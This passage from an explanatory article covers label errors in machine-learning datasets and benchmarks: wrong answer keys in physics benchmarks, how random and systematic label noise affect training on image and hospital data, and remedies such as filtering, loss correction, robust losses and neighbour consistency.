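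CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, is a fairer test. The physicists reviewed every question, regardless of the model's answer, and found 30 faulty. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on the otherwise unchanged set. Some of the gain may have come because the repairs also made the questions clearer, though the researchers tried to add only what was needed for a unique answer.

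A benchmark can contain wrong answers even if its problems weren't chosen because models failed them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) consists of 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists and kept whether or not AI could solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all matched the model's answers, which raised its score to 49 out of 50.

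If the researchers had kept only the problems that GPT-6 Astra appeared to fail, most of the problems in their benchmark would have had wrong answer keys. The model's one real failure was on an unusual problem that asks for an equation that produces a given curve. No model solved it, and the researchers say the intended solution involves some play on the wording.

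## What wrong labels do to training

A neural network can learn a lot from badly labelled data if the errors are random. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one still got 91% of the test digits right. Errors with a pattern are more harmful, because the network learns the pattern. In another experiment on the same dataset, only 30% of the labels were wrong, but the errors always confused the same digits, and accuracy fell to 53%.

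Real datasets contain both kinds of error. Removing suspicious labels from ImageNet's training set improved a standard model by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on how long it trained. In a study of hospital records, removing disputed labels from the training data made almost no difference, but removing them from the test data noticeably changed the model's measured performance.

### Patterns first, errors later

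Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. The photographs then had no relation to the labels, so a network could match the labels only by memorising them. A small version of the Inception network scored 100% on the training set and 9.8% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes gives. On ImageNet, a larger version matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels, and still matched about 90% when trained with techniques meant to prevent memorisation.

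It is odd that networks learn anything general from real data if they can memorise anything, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle. The order in which networks learn explains part of it. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they memorised the wrong ones.

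The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a simple explanation of why networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. Each training step adjusts the network to make the recorded labels more probable. Suppose that 80 of 100 cat photographs have the label "cat" and the other 20 have random labels. The 80 push the network in much the same direction, while the 20 push in different directions and largely cancel out. The 20 dominate the adjustments only once the network fits the 80, and it then learns them one at a time.

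This suggests an easy remedy, early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy peaks. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slows memorisation with little harm to what the network learns from real labels.

Neither remedy should help much with systematic errors. If hundreds of photos of pet ferrets have the label "black-footed ferret", they all push the network's weights in the same direction, and the network learns the mistake as early as it learns a real class.

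### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose that a share e of the labels in a dataset with K classes is wrong, and that the errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. If a class is correct for a given kind of image with probability p, the share of such images recorded under that class is

recorded share = e / (K − 1) + (1 − eK / (K − 1)) × p

The first term is the same for every class, and the second grows with p as long as e is below (K − 1) / K. The class with the highest true probability therefore also has the highest recorded share, so the best prediction stays the same. With ten classes, this holds until 90% of the labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy under this condition without any special treatment of the errors. Their result holds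 only as the amount of training data grows without limit.

With a finite dataset, random errors still do harm because they shrink the differences between classes. If 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, clear images of cats are labeled "cat" 40% of the time and given each other label about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points instead of 100. Random variation in these percentages shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap a third as large takes roughly nine times as many labels.

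Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, measured this cost. They kept a fixed set of correct labels and added random ones:

| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy of the best network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct class among five guesses) |

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The square-root argument predicts a similar increase, by a factor of 51 / 11, or about 4.6. Including the random labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 labels to 510,000.

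These results look much better than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell steadily as they randomised more labels. Zhang's group overwrote correct labels, so their networks had fewer correct examples at higher noise levels. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. A dataset with a fixed number of photographs is closer to Zhang's case, because every wrong label takes the place of a correct one.

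### When errors follow a pattern

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, switched MNIST labels between similar digits. They relabeled some 2s as 7s, some 3s as 8s and some 7s as 1s, and swapped labels between some 5s and 6s. The other five digits kept their correct labels. Switching 20% of the labels on the affected digits lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 97.5%, but switching 60% lowered it to 53.0%.

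When 60% of the labels for the affected digits are wrong, most 2s are labeled "7", so the network learns to classify 2s as 7s. If it gets the five affected digits wrong and the other five right, its accuracy should be about 50%, which is close to the result. Only 30% of all the labels are wrong. If those errors were spread randomly across all digits and all wrong labels, 70% of the 2s would still have the right label, and each wrong label would appear on only about 3% of them.

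Rolnick and colleagues found a similar threshold. Even with 20 wrong or random labels for every correct one, a bias in those labels towards particular classes did little harm until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

That is reassuring for images that clearly belong to one class, but errors that follow a pattern can change the answer for uncertain cases at much lower error rates. Suppose the hospital's coders fail to record 35% of diabetes cases and never record diabetes by mistake. Among patients with a 70% chance of diabetes, only 0.65 × 70% = 45.5% have the code. A model trained on the codes learns that such patients probably don't have diabetes. It predicts the disease only when the true probability is above 0.5 / 0.65, or about 77%.

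The ranking of patients stays the same in this example, because a patient with a higher true probability also has a higher chance of having a code. A researcher who knew about the missing codes could lower the model's threshold. AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, would not change if the model had enough data.

Label errors can even change how a model ranks patients by risk if the error rate differs between kinds of patients. Suppose 50% of simple cases and 60% of complicated ones have diabetes, and coders miss 10% of the diabetes diagnoses in the simple cases but 40% in the complicated ones. The recorded shares are then 45% and 36%, so the model learns that complicated patients are at lower risk. More data would only make the model more certain of this false ranking. The concern is plausible for MIMIC-III because Searle and colleagues suspected that hurried coders miss more in complicated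 cases.

### Wrong labels from web searches

Most experiments on label noise use errors that researchers made up. Jiang, Huang and colleagues collected real ones for *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019). They ran image searches for the classes in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 of ImageNet's classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), and had three to five people check whether each result matched its class. They replaced between 0% and 80% of the correct training images with search results that people had rejected. For comparison, they made training sets with the same shares of random errors.

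The table shows the highest accuracy during training, averaged over ten noise levels. "Fine-tuned" means that the network had already trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Random errors | Search errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ImageNet | From scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars | From scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars | Fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% |

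Search errors did less harm than random ones in three of the four comparisons. The exception is unusual because the fine-tuned network had already learned Mini-ImageNet's classes from ImageNet.

This is compatible with the finding that systematic errors are worse, because many of the rejected search results show things that belong to none of the classes, so they don't teach the network to confuse one class with another. They also tend to resemble the correct images. Similarly, when Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10, images of other classes from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself.

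ImageNet's "canoe" class includes kayaks, which have no class of their own, so a network that learns to label kayaks as canoes loses no accuracy on the other classes. The "tiger cat" class includes tigers, which do have their own class, so these errors could train a network to label tigers as tiger cats.

Search errors were also harder to counteract. Early stopping would have helped a lot with random errors, because accuracy fell a long way after its peak, but with search errors it fell much less, and on Stanford Cars hardly at all. Jiang and colleagues think networks may not learn patterns first on such data. Another possibility is that the network learns the errors along with the patterns, because the rejected images look much like the correct ones.

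The paper's most practical advice is to start from a network already trained on cleaner data. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better after fine-tuning on the noisy datasets, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88.

### Removing a tenth of ImageNet's training images

Beyer's group, who made the ReaL labels, also tested whether cleaning ImageNet's training set would help. They used ten-fold cross-validation to get the BiT-L model's prediction for every training image. They then removed every image whose label differed from the prediction, which left about 90% of the set.

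They also tried a different loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The standard one makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so a higher probability for "desk" leaves less for "computer mouse". The alternative treats the 1,000 classes as separate yes-or-no questions, so both can have a high probability. But it doesn't add the missing labels, so a photograph labelled only "computer mouse" still counts as having no desk.

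The table shows the accuracy that Beyer and colleagues report for ResNet-50 after 90, 270 and 900 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Training | Original labels: 90 | 270 | 900 | ReaL labels: 90 | 270 | 900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.0% | 76.9% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Yes-or-no loss | 76.3% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Cleaned images | 76.4% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 82.8% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
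| Both | 76.6% | 78.2% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 84.1% |

Cleaning adds only 0.3 points on the ReaL labels after 90 epochs but 1.7 after 900, mostly because the standard model gets worse. This would be expected if long training gives a network time to memorise wrong labels. Larger networks declined more, with ResNet-152 losing 1.8 points between 90 and 900 epochs, compared with 0.9 for ResNet-50.

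It is impressive that removing more than 100,000 images helped at all, since the filter must also have removed many correctly labelled ones. BiT-L would reject "computer mouse" whenever it scored "desk" higher, as well as difficult images that it misclassified. Like confident learning, it would also miss most of the systematic errors.

The ReaL scores may slightly favour the cleaned set. BiT-L was one of the six models that proposed candidate labels for ReaL, so a network trained on images whose labels matched BiT-L's predictions might score slightly higher on ReaL.

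### Adding the missing labels

Instead of removing images, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, added labels to all 1.28 million training images without any human annotation. Chen and Kanan work at the University of Rochester. Their method has four steps:

1. Find regions that probably contain an object, using the internal features of DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels.
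2. Keep the regions that best match the image's original label. For this they used the label maps from *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), an earlier project in which a strong classifier labelled each part of every training image.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the original label from the features of those regions alone.
4. Run the classifier on every region, and give each class the highest probability it gets in any region.

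Restricting the classifier to regions matters because a classifier trained on whole photographs learns to predict "computer mouse" from the desk. More than 20% of the training images had several confident labels.

The researchers then trained five networks from scratch twice, once on the original labels and once on the new ones. They tested the networks on ImageNet and, after further training, on COCO and VOC, two datasets in which a photograph can have several labels. The scores for COCO and VOC are mean average precision, which is high if a model ranks photographs containing an object above those without it.

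| Network | Original ImageNet labels | ReaL labels | COCO | VOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 78.7 | 84.1 → 85.6 | 77.0 → 78.9 | 89.2 → 90.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3 → 80.2 | 84.7 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.2 | 90.4 → 92.2 |
| ViT-small | 81.4 → 82.0 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 91.0 → 93.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7 → 83.4 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 83.0 → 84.7 | 92.7 → 94.5 |
| ViT-large | 84.6 → 84.3 | 88.6 → 89.3 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 93.4 → 95.0 |

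The two largest networks got slightly worse on the original labels but better on everything else. Judged only on the original validation set, the new labels would have looked harmful. The gains on COCO and VOC are the strongest evidence that the new labels helped, because those datasets don't share ImageNet's labelling conventions.

Fine-tuning a trained model on the new labels can improve its accuracy almost as much as full retraining. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, originally trained on the old labels, for 20 more epochs on the new ones, and its ReaL accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.4%.

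These gains come from adding missing labels rather than correcting wrong ones. The method keeps the original label at full strength, so a pet ferret remains a "black-footed ferret" whatever the regional classifier predicts. Some of the improvement may also come from the knowledge of DINOv3, a strong model, which reaches the new networks through the labels, rather than from fixing label errors. The 2021 label maps, which also come from a strong model, achieved more than half of the gain, raising ResNet-50's ReaL accuracy to 85.0%.

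### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compares a hospital's records with a second list of diagnoses. MIMIC-III has no such list. Midwives at the Coombe Hospital in Dublin used a drop-down menu to record diabetes that developed during pregnancy. The diabetes team kept a separate list of patients whose glucose tests had confirmed the diagnosis.

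| | On the diabetes team's list | Not on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes in the hospital record | 3,388 | 771 |
| No diabetes in the hospital record | 564 | 32,928 |

The records omit 564 of the 3,952 confirmed cases (14%), and 771 of the 4,159 recorded cases (18.5%) are unconfirmed. Together, these make up 3.5% of all pregnancies.

The researchers trained logistic regression models to predict the diagnosis from information available at about 12 weeks of pregnancy. They left out 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing. They made the "validated" data by removing the patients on whom the two sources disagreed, not by correcting any labels.

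| Training labels | Test labels | AUROC | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital record | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | Hospital record | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Cleaning the training data made no real difference, and three types of more flexible model gave similar results. Testing on the hospital's labels lowered average precision by 0.055. Someone comparing this model with one from another hospital could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in quality.

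Outside 2020, about 16% of the recorded cases had no confirmation. If those patients were no more likely than other healthy patients to get a high risk score, AUROC would have fallen from 0.817 to about 0.84 × 0.817 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.77. It fell only to 0.814, so the unconfirmed patients must have had risk scores nearly as high as those of the confirmed ones. Some of them may have had diabetes and been missing from the team's list, which people also maintained by hand. Either way, labels like these would do little harm in training, because a model would learn the same risk factors from them.

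Germaine and colleagues also changed labels at random. Performance declined gradually as they added errors to the training set. False diagnoses did more damage than missing ones, partly because nearly nine in ten patients don't have diabetes. Mislabelling 10% of those patients produces three quarters as many false cases as there are real ones.

Adding false diagnoses to the test set first lowered average precision and then raised it. Once most patients in the test set have the label "diabetes", almost any prediction of diabetes matches its label. A model can therefore score high on a badly labelled test set even if it predicts diagnoses poorly.

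### Filtering, loss correction and robust losses

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If p is 0.9 the loss is 0.1, and if p is 0.01 it is 4.6. A mislabelled example that the model hasn't memorised therefore has a large loss and a strong influence on training.

**Filtering** ignores examples with a large loss. The rule is to use an example only if

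−log p ≤ γ

With a loss threshold of γ = 1, training skips every example whose recorded label gets a probability below 37% from the model. The filter has to start before the model memorises the wrong labels, because memorising them makes their loss small too. It also skips difficult examples with correct labels, and it keeps systematic label errors that the model has learned.

Jiang and colleagues combined a filter of this kind with mix-up, a technique that trains on blends of two examples. On Mini-ImageNet with 50% wrong labels, their method raised peak accuracy by 16.3 points for random errors but only 2.4 for search errors. When they trained a network on WebVision, a set of 2.4 million search results for ImageNet's classes, their method raised its accuracy on ImageNet's validation set to 67.5%, from 61.7% with ordinary training.

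**Loss correction** uses the transition matrix, whose rows give the probability of each recorded label for each true class. In the diabetes example, the matrix is

| True class | Recorded as diabetes | Recorded as no diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| No diabetes | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that the model gives a patient a probability d of having diabetes. The patient should then have a diabetes code with probability 0.65d. "Forward" correction compares this number, instead of d, with the record:

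- If the patient has the code, the loss is −log(0.65d).
- If not, the loss is −log(1 − 0.65d).

In the earlier example, 70% of the patients have diabetes and 45.5% have the code. The average loss is lowest when 0.65d = 0.455, so the model learns d = 0.70, the true probability. Without the correction, it would learn 0.455.

"Backward" correction changes the loss itself, using the inverse of the matrix. Write L₁ for the ordinary loss if the label is "diabetes" and L₀ for the loss if it is "no diabetes". A patient without the code keeps the loss L₀, while a patient with the code gets

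(L₁ − 0.35 × L₀) / 0.65

For a patient who has diabetes, the average over both possible records is 0.65 × (L₁ − 0.35 × L₀) / 0.65 + 0.35 × L₀ = L₁, which is the loss with a correct label. But the corrected loss can be negative, and dividing by small numbers can make training unstable. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually worked better.

Both corrections need the matrix, which researchers rarely know. To estimate it, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an image that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence, assume the assignment is correct, and use the network's probabilities for that image as the class's row of the matrix. The table shows accuracy when 60% of the labels of the affected classes were wrong.

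| Dataset | No correction | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, the correction undoes nearly all the damage. It is less reliable when the matrix is estimated, partly because the estimate can mix up two classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, cats and dogs swapped labels 60% of the time, so the images most often labelled "cat" were dogs, and the method treated a dog as a typical cat. No algorithm can tell from the noisy labels alone that the two names are swapped.

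On a million clothing photographs with real label errors, forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training the same kind of network on just 50,000 correctly labelled photographs gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million photographs with forward correction and then on the 50,000. Where possible, checking some of the labels is probably the best first step.

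**Noise-robust losses** don't need a matrix. A simple example is 1 − p, which can never exceed 1, however confident the model is that the label is wrong. If random errors affect a share e of the labels, the average loss is

e + (1 − eK / (K − 1)) × (loss with the correct label)

The errors multiply the clean loss by the same factor as in the earlier formula for random errors, and add a constant. As long as that factor is positive, the model that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. This works because the losses for all K possible labels always add up to K − 1. Cross-entropy lacks this property, and the guarantee doesn't cover systematic errors.

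These losses can be hard to train with because they also give little weight to correctly labelled examples that are difficult to classify. Patrini and colleagues tried three robust losses and had to add a layer to the network before two of them would work. With 60% systematic errors, those two scored about 71% on MNIST, compared with 53.0% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the same two beat cross-entropy with a 32-layer network (60.0% and 61.8%, against 53.6%), but none of the three did with a 14-layer network. Even without added errors, one of the three scored only 76.0% with the smaller network, compared with 87.8% for cross-entropy.

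### Flipped COVID-19 labels

Researchers developed most of these remedies for images. Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, tried three methods on tables of blood tests and vital signs, from which a neural network had to predict whether an emergency patient had COVID-19:

- Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and spreads ε over the other classes, so the network never aims for complete certainty.
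- Mix-up trains on blends of two patients. If λ is 0.7, the new example has 0.7 × the first patient's values + 0.3 × the second's, and its label is the same blend of their labels.
- Neighbour consistency adds a penalty when the network's prediction for a patient differs from its predictions for the ten most similar patients. The total loss is cross-entropy + α × penalty.

The training set had 22,737 emergency visits to a Portsmouth hospital, 1,182 of them with a positive test. The researchers changed up to 40% of the positive labels to negative, and 0.5% of the negative ones to positive. Even when they changed 40% of the positive labels, only about 2.6% of all labels were wrong. The table shows AUROC on five test sets.

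| Test set | Ordinary training, no added errors | Ordinary, 40% | Neighbour consistency, no added errors | Neighbour consistency, 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portsmouth | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Birmingham | 0.858 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.922 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| Oxford, second wave | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Oxford, first wave | 0.843 | 0.805 | 0.845 | 0.842 |

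Ordinary training lost about 3 to 4 points, and neighbour consistency recovered most of the loss. The first-wave Oxford set is the most trustworthy test, because its negative patients came to hospital before the pandemic and so can't be missed cases. Neighbour consistency also had its largest advantage on that set, at 3.7 points.

With 40% of positive labels flipped, neighbour consistency improved the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure close to average precision) on only two of the five test sets. On the first-wave Oxford set, it fell from 0.122 to 0.090. With 10% flipped, AUROC hardly differed between the two methods.

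Mix-up did about as well as neighbour consistency, and combining the two brought a small further gain that could be due to chance. Label smoothing did worst of the three. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because smoothing makes every label less certain, although most were correct.

Neighbour consistency worked best when the network first trained for about 30 epochs with the ordinary loss. That fits the earlier finding that networks learn patterns before they learn wrong labels, because a patient's neighbours are useful only once the network can tell which patients are alike. The method would not help if coders or tests missed the same kind of patient every time, since the neighbours would have the same wrong label.
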